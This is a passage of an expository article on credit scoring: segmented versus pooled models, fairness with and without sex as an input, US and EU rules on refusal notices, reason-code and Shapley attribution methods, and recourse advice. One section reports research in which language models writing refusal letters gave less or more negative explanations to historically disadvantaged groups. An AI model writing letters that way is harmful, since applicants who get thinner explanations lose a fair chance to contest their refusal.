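Separate models are the most flexible, but each one learns only from the borrowers in its own segment. Suppose a new account should cost most borrowers 10 points, but only 4 points for a group that makes up 10% of them. A pooled scorecard will deduct about 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points from everyone, which is 5.4 too many for the group. A separate scorecard has no such bias, but its estimate is noisier. If 5% of borrowers default, 20 points double the odds, and equal numbers of borrowers have zero, one or two new accounts, the standard error of the estimated penalty is about $160/\sqrt{n}$ points, where $n$ is the number of borrowers. Combining bias and noise gives the typical error for the group:

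| Borrowers in the group | Pooled scorecard | Separate scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $\sqrt{5.4^2 + 2.3^2} = 5.9$ points | 7.2 points |
| 5,000 | $\sqrt{5.4^2 + 0.7^2} = 5.4$ points | 2.3 points |

The separate scorecard becomes more accurate than the pooled rule once the group has about 790 borrowers. If the right penalty for the group were 8 points instead of 4, the group would need about 7,100 borrowers. So the pooled rule is usually more accurate for a small group with a slightly different pattern, even though it applies the wrong penalty to that group.

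A model with interactions can do better than either a pooled rule or separate rules. With 500 borrowers, an estimate that gives 60% weight to the pooled estimate and 40% to the separate one has a typical error of 4.8 points. Modellers get a similar effect by penalising interactions during training, so that the model departs from the pooled rule only when the evidence for a difference is strong enough.

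Tests on real lending data have mostly favoured using a single scorecard for all customers. Bijak and Thomas tested segmentation on loan applications to two British banks and on records from a European credit bureau, with 7,835, 39,858 and 186,574 customers. They compared a single scorecard with sets of scorecards for segments chosen by three kinds of decision tree, and required at least 100 bad accounts per segment, or 500 in the largest dataset. None of the sets was considerably better than the single scorecard. On the smallest dataset, two of the three were worse on new customers, by 3 to 5 points of the Gini coefficient (twice the AUC, minus one). The segments themselves often separated good borrowers from bad ones well, but the scorecards within them then added less.

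Bijak and Thomas also built an artificial dataset in which a feature raised risk in one group and lowered it in another. Two of the tree methods barely improved on a single scorecard, because they chose segments that differed in default rate and so grouped together people with similar default rates but opposite patterns. The third method chose segments by how well the resulting scorecards fitted, and it separated the groups. It is therefore the better choice for a lender that wants to correct an over-generalised rule. Bijak and Thomas think such reversals are unusual in banking, but did not measure their frequency.

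Segmentation seems to help even less with more flexible models. *Evaluating machine learning models for credit risk prediction across retail segments* (Pieters, 2026) used 79,130 South African retail loans to compare a pooled machine-learning model with separate models for three credit products. The pooled model had an AUC of 0.785, against 0.772 for the separate models combined. The gain was largest for the smallest product, where the AUC rose from 0.742 to 0.821. That product had only 3,254 training loans, so its own model was probably noisy. The segments were products rather than types of borrower, but the result is consistent with Blattner and Nelson's finding that separate training did little for minority mortgage applicants.

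### Decoupled classifiers and preference guarantees

Computer scientists have studied the same choice for groups defined by traits such as race or sex. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, propose training a separate classifier for each group when it is ethical and legal to do so. If $g(x)$ is the applicant's group and $c_1, \dots, c_K$ are the classifiers, the decoupled classifier is

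$$\gamma(x) = c_{g(x)}(x).$$

The method works with any learning algorithm. The designer must specify a joint loss, a formula that explicitly sets how much accuracy to give up for fairness between the groups.

Dwork and colleagues define the cost of coupling as the largest possible difference in loss between the best single classifier and the best decoupled one, which uses a separate rule for each group. Suppose that half of the people in each of two equally large groups have opened a new account. In the first group, everyone with a new account defaults and everyone else repays, while in the second group the reverse is true. A linear classifier can use group membership to raise or lower one group's scores, but it cannot reverse the effect of a new account. At best, it is right about everyone in one group and half of the other, for an overall error rate of 25%, and its designer has to decide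 which group will bear the errors. Two decoupled classifiers would make no mistakes. Dwork and colleagues prove that the cost of coupling is large for both linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size. A tree of unlimited size avoids this cost because it can first split by group.

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, argue that a model that treats groups differently should benefit every group. They set two conditions. Write $R_g(h)$ for the error rate of model $h$ in group $g$, $h_g$ for the group's own model, $h_0$ for a pooled model that ignores group membership, and $h_{g'}$ for another group's model. Then for every group,

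$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_0) \quad\text{and}\quad R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_{g'}).$$

The first condition, rationality, means each group does at least as well with its own model as with the pooled one. The second, envy-freeness, means no group would do better with another group's model. If applicants new to credit had an error rate of 12% on their own scorecard and 10% on a pooled one, their scorecard would fail the first condition. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) extends the idea to cases where the designer has no demographic data by learning the groups and their models together.

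These guarantees assume that people want accurate predictions, as patients usually do, but loan applicants mostly want approval. If a pooled model underestimates a group's risk, a separate model could satisfy both conditions and still lead to more refusals for that group. Some of those refusals would spare people debts they could not repay, but others would deny loans to people who would have repaid.

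### When group information makes predictions worse

Adding group membership to a model can also reduce accuracy for some groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained logistic regressions to detect sleep apnoea, with and without age and sex as inputs. These are the error rates on the training data:

| Group | People | Without age and sex | With age and sex |
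|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The model became more accurate overall but less accurate for young men and older women. It had one adjustment for sex and one for each age band, so women of all ages shared the same adjustment for sex. If that adjustment suits young women, it may be wrong for older ones. The increases in error are small, equivalent to about one extra mistake among the young men and three among the older women, but Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the harm also appeared in test data.

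They repeated the comparison on six medical datasets. With the same kind of model, at least one group had a statistically significant loss in at least four of the datasets. However, with 28 groups tested at the 10% significance level, chance alone could produce about three such results if there were no correction for multiple tests. The study is better evidence that using group information can cause harm than of how often it does.

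Separate models removed the problem in one dataset but increased the error rate for HIV-positive patients over 30 in another. No technique worked everywhere, so Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend checking each group and using the model without group information for any group whose predictions become less accurate when that information is added. In a model of deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, adding race and sex reduced the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. A lender could do the same check on its segments. It should then test the final choice on new borrowers, because when several models are compared on a small group, the best result is partly due to chance.

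### Scoring with and without sex

Most developed countries prohibit lenders from using an applicant's sex in their decisions. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) studied the effects of this ban in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, using 79,386 car loans that a European bank made from 2003 to 2009. Women had 27% of the loans, and 1.30% of women missed two payments in a row, compared with 1.82% of men. Andreeva and Matuszyk built four logistic regressions: one that included sex, one that left it out, one for men only and one for women only.

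With the other features held constant, a woman's odds of default were 37% lower than a man's. Yet the AUC on test data was 0.890 with or without sex as a feature, because marital status, income and occupation carried much of the same information. Removing those three features as well lowered the AUC to 0.881. The separate models had a combined AUC of 0.894, but the improvement over one model was not statistically significant.

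Sex made more difference to who would get a loan. Andreeva and Matuszyk simulated refusals among unmarried customers, partly because husbands often apply on behalf of married couples. If the lender refused 60% of them, the refusal rates would be:

| Model | Unmarried men | Unmarried women |
|---|---|---|
| Without sex | 65% | 54% |
| With sex | 71% | 45% |

The unisex model favours men, who repaid less often than women, and it does not make refusal rates equal. A lender that wanted equal rates could use the separate models and approve the same share of each sex. The data included only approved loans, and 60% is a high refusal rate, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

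Comparing the separate models with the unisex model also reveals an over-generalised rule. Being single rather than married multiplied the odds of default by 5.4 for men but by only 2.3 for women. For divorced borrowers, the figures were 10.6 and 2.9. Both differences are more than four times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The unisex model multiplied the odds by 4.3 for single borrowers of either sex, which is close to the men's figure because most of the borrowers were men. Adding one adjustment for sex to that model would lower the predicted risk for all women, but it would still penalise single women too much relative to married women.

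Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, tested a wider range of models and rules. They used data on more than 300,000 borrowers from the lender Home Credit to simulate three regimes, in which lenders can collect and use data on gender, can collect it but not use it in individual decisions, or can do neither. Machine-learning models were less discriminatory and more profitable than logistic regression. Excluding gender also changed which other features the machine-learning models built and selected.

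INSEAD's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an account by one of the researchers, reports that excluding gender multiplied discrimination by about 2.8 and reduced profit by about 0.25%. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* adds that in one simulation, using gender reduced women's refusal rates by 30% to 50% without changing men's.

The measure of discrimination compares repayment rates among approved men and approved women. If 96% of approved women repay but only 94% of approved men do, the lender may be holding women to a stricter standard. But a gap can also arise when everyone faces the same standard. If a lender with perfect information approves everybody whose risk is below 10%, the average risk may be 4% among approved women and 6% among approved men, because more women are far below the cut-off. The increase in the gap when gender is excluded is therefore more informative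 than the size of the gap in any one model. However, an increase by a ratio of 2.8 could still start from a small gap.

Kelley and colleagues also tried methods for lenders that aren't allowed to use gender directly. Rebalancing the training data so that women count as much as men reduced discrimination, but generally also reduced profit somewhat. INSEAD uses work experience to explain why. Suppose a woman with three years of experience is as good a risk as a man with five. A model trained mostly on men refuses everyone with three years, while a rebalanced one may approve them all, including men who are poor risks.

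A second model that guessed each applicant's gender from other data reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. Its guesses were up to 91% accurate, but if about 80% of borrowers are men, the global average that INSEAD gives, guessing "man" every time would be about 80% accurate. Scoring people by guessed gender is open to the same moral objection as using recorded gender, and some of the guesses are wrong.

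### Judging people by group statistics

The case for using sex in credit scoring is that women otherwise lose points because of men's defaults. The objection is that men who repay then lose points because other men default. In the car-loan data, more than 98% of both men and women kept up their payments, so nearly all the men who lost points for their sex would have been good borrowers.

Defenders of using sex can reply that lenders always use other people's records to judge an applicant's credit risk. Andreeva and Matuszyk cite the statistician David Hand's point that nobody can estimate a person's probability of default from that person's case alone. A unisex model also relies on group statistics, and since most of the borrowers are men, it scores women largely on men's records. But this reply does not show that all group statistics are equally acceptable. Unlike sex, credit utilisation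 reflects something applicants did, and they can lower it.

Using group information would not always help disadvantaged groups. In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 personal loans from an American online lending platform whose model did not use race or sex. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. The annual return was 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, which suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk. It was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that Black borrowers paid too little for theirs.

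The platform did not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own models on the same features. The model without race and sex overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding both corrected the errors. They estimate that using them would raise approval rates by 1.5 percentage points for women but lower them by about 3 points for Black applicants, whose average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. These figures depend on race and sex inferred from applicants' details, and on a reconstruction of the platform's decisions.

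Someone who supports using sex because it makes scores more accurate for women would therefore need another reason to oppose using race. One possible reason is that race may be a proxy for circumstances that a lender could measure directly, such as unstable earnings. Suriyakumar and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where including race can make health differences seem to come from an unchangeable trait and draw attention away from their social causes. Better data on borrowers' circumstances could correct some of the errors without scoring anyone by race, but only if lenders can obtain it.

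## Telling a refused applicant why

A refused applicant needs to know what counted against her and, if possible, what would change the decision. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, give her a right to the specific principal reasons. A lender cannot just write that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

### What American lenders must disclose

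*Comment for 1002.9* is part of the official commentary on Regulation B by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance. It gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate only to factors the system scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. It must disclose a factor even if the applicant would be puzzled by the connection with repayment, such as the age of her car. No fixed number of reasons is required, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help.

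The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If a feature has opposite effects in two groups, the same phrase can therefore mean opposite things. In the new-accounts example with a cut-off of 625, the lender refuses established applicants who opened two accounts and new-to-credit applicants who opened none. It could give both groups the reason "number of recently opened accounts". The reason would be accurate for both, but the new-to-credit applicants would have to work out for themselves that they had opened too few.

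A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if credit inquiries are among them. Those factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused the application for other reasons, so under the commentary, disclosing them does not replace giving the lender's own reasons.

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB reminded lenders that they must explain a refusal even if an advanced algorithm made the decision (CU Times, *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning*, 2022). In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the reasons listed do not accurately and specifically describe why they refused someone. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

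Lenders' duties to applicants stayed the same after the withdrawal. According to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*, circulars are policy statements that impose no legal requirements on lenders, so the duty always came from the statute and the regulation. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* reports that the CFPB withdrew all 67 documents at once and said the step was not necessarily final. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a note by a consumer law centre, adds that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice. The CFPB did amend Regulation B in 2026, but the amendments listed in GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes,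 not notices of refusal.

Some states go further. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state has since adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

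### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her finances as too weak. The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

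The Court also suggested that an agency could explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is closer to advice than an American list of factors, and the new-to-credit applicant would learn from it whether her new accounts counted for or against her.

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) adds rights specific to borrowers. Member states had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. If a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a person to explain the assessment and its logic, listen to the consumer's view and review the decision. A lender that refuses credit must tell the consumer without delay and mention any automated processing. The directive does not cover mortgages or, in general, loans above €100,000.

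The EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* points out that these include credit scoring. It applies only where no other EU law already provides it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The data protection regulation and the directive therefore give a refused borrower a firmer basis for demanding an explanation.

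### Calculating the reasons from a scorecard

The American commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons for a refusal. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and pick the factors on which she fell furthest below it. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. Lenders may use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

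These two methods can put different reasons first. For example, on the scorecard printed near the start, an applicant gets −13 points for using 70% of her revolving credit, −9 for having opened her first account five years ago and −4 for never having been in arrears on 90% of her accounts. The averages behind the next table are invented, and her other features match them. Applicants who narrowly passed average +1 point for the age of their oldest account, so she is 10 points short of them on that feature.

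| Feature | Her points | Short of all applicants | Short of those who narrowly passed | Short of those who narrowly passed with files as young as hers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | −13 | 12 | 4 | 15 |
| Age of oldest account | −9 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Accounts never in arrears | −4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | −26 | 21 | 17 | 17 |

The main reason given for refusing an applicant can depend on which other applicants she is compared with, even when her file and the scorecard stay the same. Suppose the main reason is her utilisation, the share of her available credit that she uses, when she is compared with all applicants. If she is instead compared with those who narrowly passed, the main reason may become the age of her oldest account, because many of them also use a lot of credit but have long records.

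The last column compares her only with approved applicants whose files are as young as hers. They needed low utilisation to pass despite their short records, so utilisation leads the list by a wide margin. The age of her oldest account drops off the list, although a longer record would have earned her up to 14 more points. This comparison helps show how someone like her gets approved, but it is risky to use as a statement of reasons. The commentary does not allow a lender to leave out a principal reason, and the results are hardly similar to those of the standard comparison with applicants who narrowly passed.

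### Calculating the reasons from a boosted-tree model

Boosted trees have no table of points, so lenders need attributions. Sudjianto and Burakov calculate them by comparing each refused applicant with real applicants who narrowly passed:

1. Group the features into blocks, such as late payments, file age and revolving credit.
2. Take the file of someone who narrowly passed and replace one whole block with the refused applicant's.
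3. Record the change in the score, and continue until every block is the refused applicant's.
4. Average each block's changes over all possible orders, then over 50 people who narrowly passed.

Replacing whole blocks avoids some impossible files. Suppose the refused applicant owes $9,000 on a $10,000 limit and the other person owes $1,000 on a $5,000 limit. Putting only the applicant's balance into the other person's file would create someone who owes $9,000 on a $5,000 limit with a recorded utilisation of 20%. Replacing balance, limit and utilisation as one block keeps them consistent. The method does not check whether different blocks are consistent with each other, so it can still combine one person's late payments with another's otherwise unusually clean record.

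The averages are Shapley values for whole blocks, so they add up exactly to the difference between the refused applicant's score and the average score of the people she is compared with. Six blocks allow 64 mixtures of two files, so 50 comparisons require 3,200 scores for each refusal.

Sudjianto and Burakov tested the method on five simulated populations in which they knew the true risk of default. They refused the riskiest 20% and explained 400 refusals in each population. Late payments were the leading reason for 57% of these applicants and revolving credit for 26%. When they repeated the calculation with the true risk formula in place of the model, the leading reason changed in 7% of cases. It changed in 32% when they switched the reference population from a random sample of applicants who narrowly passed to those the trees treated as most similar to each refused applicant.

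One of these applicants had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The attributions below are in log-odds of default, so positive numbers count against her.

| | Random narrow passers | Similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
| Their average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Share with a late payment | 54% | 100% |
| Attribution: late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
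| Attribution: revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Attribution: file age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Attribution: all other blocks | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| Total difference | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The explanation for a refusal can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. In this case, a random sample used as much of their credit as the refused applicant did but had fewer late payments, so that comparison attributes the refusal to her late payments. Similar applicants all had late payments too but used about half as much of their credit, so when she is compared with them, her use of revolving credit explains most of the refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change in explanation was unusually large. Both explanations add up to the total, so that does not favour either one.

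File age shows how a correct reason can mislead. Her oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet file age was the second-largest reason in the first comparison. In the simulation, a long record counts against people who use a lot of their credit. A notice that listed "length of credit history" would be accurate, but almost any reader would think her record was too short.

When an attribution covers a block of features, the lender also has to choose how to word the reason. An attribution for revolving credit does not show whether the problem was her balance, her limit or the ratio between them. Her limit was close to the average for similar applicants and her balance was twice their average, so "high utilisation" would be a reasonable description. In other cases the lender would need to look further before naming a feature.

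### Conditional weight of evidence

The same October 2026 paper proposes a way to measure how much a feature reveals about default once the lender knows the rest of the file. For block $j$, the conditional weight of evidence is

$$W_j = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_{-j}}{1-p_{-j}} ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of default given the whole file and $p_{-j}$ is the probability given everything except block $j$. Suppose people with the same record apart from revolving credit default 10% of the time, and the applicant's revolving credit raises her risk to 20%. The odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25, so the evidence is ln(2.25), or 0.81.

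This does not depend on which approved applicants are chosen. For the woman in the table, the true values were +2.01 for late payments and +1.05 for revolving credit, so both made default more likely. An analyst unsure which version of her reasons to trust would learn that both reasons were real.

Conditional evidence cannot replace the reasons, though, because it describes actual default risk, while a notice has to explain the score. Its values also do not sum to the total evidence. If a credit file recorded the same late payment in two blocks, both would get zero, because each would add no information once the lender knew the other. A list of reasons based on these values would then omit the late payment. In the simulation, the values summed to noticeably less than the total evidence for 75% to 81% of refused applicants. Revolving credit, for example, accounted for 0.42 of the average score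 difference but added only 0.19 of evidence, because it overlaps with late payments and other entries.

To estimate $p_{-j}$, a lender can train a second model without the block. Sudjianto and Burakov got better results by training it to predict the full model's probabilities instead of actual defaults. Typical errors were 0.09 to 0.18, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 when it was trained on defaults. For revolving credit and late payments, the estimates had the right sign in at least 99% of the cases where the evidence was material. For instalment debt, the typical error was almost as large as the variation that the method was meant to measure.

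These results come from a simulation in which the full model was nearly as accurate as the true formula and the lender had seen how all kinds of applicants repay. Real lenders usually have data only on people whom an earlier policy approved. When the researchers trained the models only on such people, the simpler method's typical error doubled for revolving credit, from 0.20 to 0.40, and more than doubled for late payments.

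### Advice on reversing a refusal

The main reason for a refusal is often not the best thing to change. In the scorecard example, the applicant falls furthest short of narrow passers on the age of her oldest account, which she can change only by waiting. But if she reduced her utilisation from 70% to 25%, she would gain 21 points, more than the 17 she needs. Researchers call this kind of advice recourse. Its cost is the effort, money or time that the change requires.

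Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, introduced AReS, which summarises recourse for a whole population. It uses two-level rules like those of MUSE, except that the inner level describes what a subgroup's refused members should change. For the new-accounts model, a summary could read:

- If the file is established and the applicant opened two accounts in the past year, wait until one of them is more than a year old.
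- If the applicant is new to credit and opened no account in the past year, open one.

AReS searches for a short list of rules that covers many refused people, reverses the decision for most who follow it, and requires changes that are easy to make. A reader can use the list to see whether one group gets more demanding advice than another. To estimate how hard each feature is to change, AReS uses people's answers about which of two features is harder to change. But it uses one estimate per feature, which assumes that changing it is equally hard for everybody. Opening an account may be much harder for someone new to credit than for someone with a long record, since another lender has to agree to it.

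FACTS, which Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, reduces the need to measure costs. It finds combinations of feature values that are common among refused people in both of two protected groups, such as men and women with high utilisation and a short record. It takes possible changes from feature values that are common among approved people. It then tries each change on the refused people and records its effectiveness,

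$$\text{eff}(a, G) = \frac{\text{members of } G \text{ whom the model approves after change } a}{\text{members of } G} .$$

The result depends on whether everyone gets the same advice. Suppose that reducing utilisation and clearing an overdue balance would each reverse the refusal for half of the men and half of the women. For men, both changes work for the same half, while for women each works for a different half. If the lender recommends one change to everybody, it helps 50% of each group. If each person can choose the change that works for them, all the women can succeed but only half of the men. FACTS calls the first view macro and the second micro. It can also compare the least effort needed for a given share of each group to succeed, or the share who can succeed within a set limit on effort.

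A change can be more effective for one group than for another even if the model applies the same rules to both. Suppose that under an ordinary scorecard, refused women are typically 5 points below the cut-off and refused men 20 points below. A change to one feature that adds 10 points will lift most of the women over the cut-off, but few of the men. The men still face a harder task, which may concern a regulator, but changing how the model uses that feature for men would not be the obvious remedy.

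### When general advice misleads a minority

Lenders and credit bureaus often give everyone the same advice, such as to use less of the available credit. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation contains a group for whom this would backfire. For applicants with no account more than 60 days overdue and an unchanged credit limit, the part of the log-odds of default that depends on utilisation $u$ is

$$(2.6 - 3.4\,\tau)\,u + u^2 ,$$

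where $\tau$ is close to 1 for very young files and close to 0 for old ones. Suppose two people each reduce their utilisation from 40% to 10%. If the oldest account is 20 years old, this expression falls from 1.20 to 0.27, which cuts the odds of default by 61%. If the oldest account is 12 months old, it rises from −0.15 to −0.07, which raises the odds by 8%.

Fewer than 29% of the simulated files were young enough for this reversal, so a population-wide curve would hide it. An applicant with a young file who followed the general advice might make sacrifices to pay off debt and then get a slightly worse score. The researchers deliberately built this reversal into the simulation, so it does not show that real borrowers with short records should use more credit.

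Before sending advice, the lender can make the proposed change in the applicant's file, adjust any entries that would change with it, and run the model again. This would catch a reversal in the model, but not an error the model makes about the applicant's group. For the recent immigrants in the earlier example, advice that accurately reflects the model would still be to open fewer accounts.

### What readers do with an explanation

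The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, has tested whether explanations help people to spot wrong decisions. Its rules do not deal directly with explaining AI, but they require firms to communicate in ways that consumers can understand, and to test this where appropriate. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves as five credit card applicants and to accept or challenge each decision. Participants earned money for correct answers. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four kinds of explanation:

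- All data: every piece of data available to the algorithm, its source and the average for past applicants.
- Features: only the features that the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction.
- Combined: the features, with their importance and direction, sources and averages.
- Combined plus rule: the same, with the exact decision rule.

*Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the letters. In one, the rule approved people with fewer than 0.5 debt collection accounts and fewer than 0.5 late payments, meaning none of either.

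The approval and one refusal were correct. Another refusal relied on a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In the other two refusals, the algorithm's logic was at fault. It refused one applicant with an income of £180,000 because of debt collection accounts alone, and it ignored another applicant's income of £280,000. The table gives the approximate share of participants who judged each case correctly.

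| Case | All data | Features | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant feature ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Describing the algorithm's logic made people worse at noticing that the logic was bad. Yet people who saw the description were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76% to 78%, compared with 72%) and more likely to find the information sufficient. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether it makes sense, or that extra information makes errors harder to spot.

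Of the people who saw all the data, 94% accepted the correct refusal, so they were not simply challenging every refusal. But that applicant's case was easy to judge, with four debt collection accounts and 96% of the credit limit in use. The "all data" letters may also have had an advantage, because they printed the ignored income next to an average of about £43,000. Everyone in the experiment received an explanation, so it cannot show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

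The finding matters for over-generalised rules, which are errors of logic, not data. An applicant whom such a rule misjudges should object, but if she receives a faithful account of the rule, she may conclude that the lender applied it correctly and not challenge the decision. Showing her the data, as Colorado will require, should help her catch a false entry, but she has no way of knowing that people like her repay more often than the rule assumes. The lender has to find that out by checking its predictions for each group.

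### Explanations written by language models

Lenders can use large language models to turn attributions into readable letters. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, published in November 2026, tested five such models from three companies on four datasets about credit, employment and education. For each dataset, the researchers trained a random forest without protected characteristics and selected 100 people with an unfavourable prediction. They gave the language models each person's features, the three largest SHAP values and the averages for people with favourable predictions.

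Each case went through three versions of the prompt. One included the person's true protected characteristics, one left them out, and one changed a characteristic such as sex but kept everything else the same. Because only that characteristic differs between the first and third versions, nothing else in the file can explain a difference between their letters.

The models' factual errors came from particular feature values rather than from group membership. But when the prompt disclosed protected characteristics, the models gave less explanation to groups that have historically faced discrimination or that stereotypes associate with worse outcomes, or they described members of those groups more negatively. Addressing both problems required using a more faithful language model, which removed the differences in accuracy, and leaving protected characteristics out of the prompt, which removed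 most of the other differences.

The credit results come from a small sample of 100 German loan applications from the 1970s, 60 from men and 40 from women. Of the applicants, 98 were foreign workers, so comparing foreign workers with others would be nearly worthless. The language models are no longer the newest, and a more accurate one would probably make fewer false statements. But better accuracy alone would not fix the differences in tone and coverage, which could occur even in letters with no false statements.

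The set-up has a further problem for legal notices. Like some of the weaker tools in the tests on American credit data, it ranked SHAP values by size regardless of sign. One letter the model generated about a refused loan listed the length of the loan and the applicant's account balance as problems, then described the credit history as a strength. This was accurate, but it took the place of a possible third reason for the refusal.

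### Tailored explanations and equal reasons

There are good reasons to adapt explanations to the reader. A first-time borrower may need to be told what utilisation means, while someone who has worked in a bank may not. Advice also has to differ if the model treats people differently, as the example with young files shows. But two people with the same file and score should receive the same reasons. If a woman's letter mentions two problems and a man's mentions three, he has a better chance of finding a mistake or getting approved next time.

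A lender can avoid much of this conflict by separating the content of an explanation from its wording. The content, which includes the features cited, the figures, and the changes that would reverse the decision, should depend only on the file that the model scored. Advice can then vary with the length of someone's record, because two people with the same record would still get the same advice. It should not vary with sex or ethnicity if the model never used them. Nor should the reference population, because comparing women with women and men with men could give two applicants with identical files different reasons.

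Wording can vary more freely, and a letter in simpler language is fine if it contains everything the longer one does. In the FCA's results, the people who felt best informed were worse at finding errors, so asking readers which version they like is a risky way to judge a letter. A lender should test whether readers of each version can identify a false entry, a bad rule and a useful next step.

If a language model writes the refusal letters, the lender can calculate the reasons and advice first and leave it only the wording. The language model doesn't need the applicant's sex or age unless the credit model used that information. The lender can then check a sample of the letters by generating each one twice, with only the sex or age in the prompt changed, and confirming that both versions contain the same reasons, figures and advice.

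## What discrimination law says about group-dependent scoring

A lender can explain a refusal accurately and still have broken discrimination law. Whether it has depends on how the applicant's group affects her score and on which law applies. Here are four typical cases:

- **Protected characteristic as an input:** the model adds 15 points for women.
- **Proxy:** the model does not use race, but it deducts points for living in certain postcodes where most residents belong to one ethnic group.
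- **Neutral feature with different effects:** the boosted-tree model from earlier deducts more points per new account from applicants with short credit records, who are more common in one group.
- **Pooled rule that misjudges a minority:** the model applies the same penalty for new accounts to everyone, although new accounts do not predict default among recent immigrants.

Using a protected characteristic itself to score customers is usually illegal in both the US and the EU. The legality of other group-dependent scoring depends largely on whether the law considers only a lender's intentions or also the effects of its practices.

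### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) originally prohibited it only for sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. Disparate treatment does not require hostility to the group. A lender that gives men fewer points because men default more often is treating them differently because of their sex, even if its statistics are accurate.

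Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which an employer required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that people could do well without them. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the Supreme Court held that they were illegal whatever the employer had intended.

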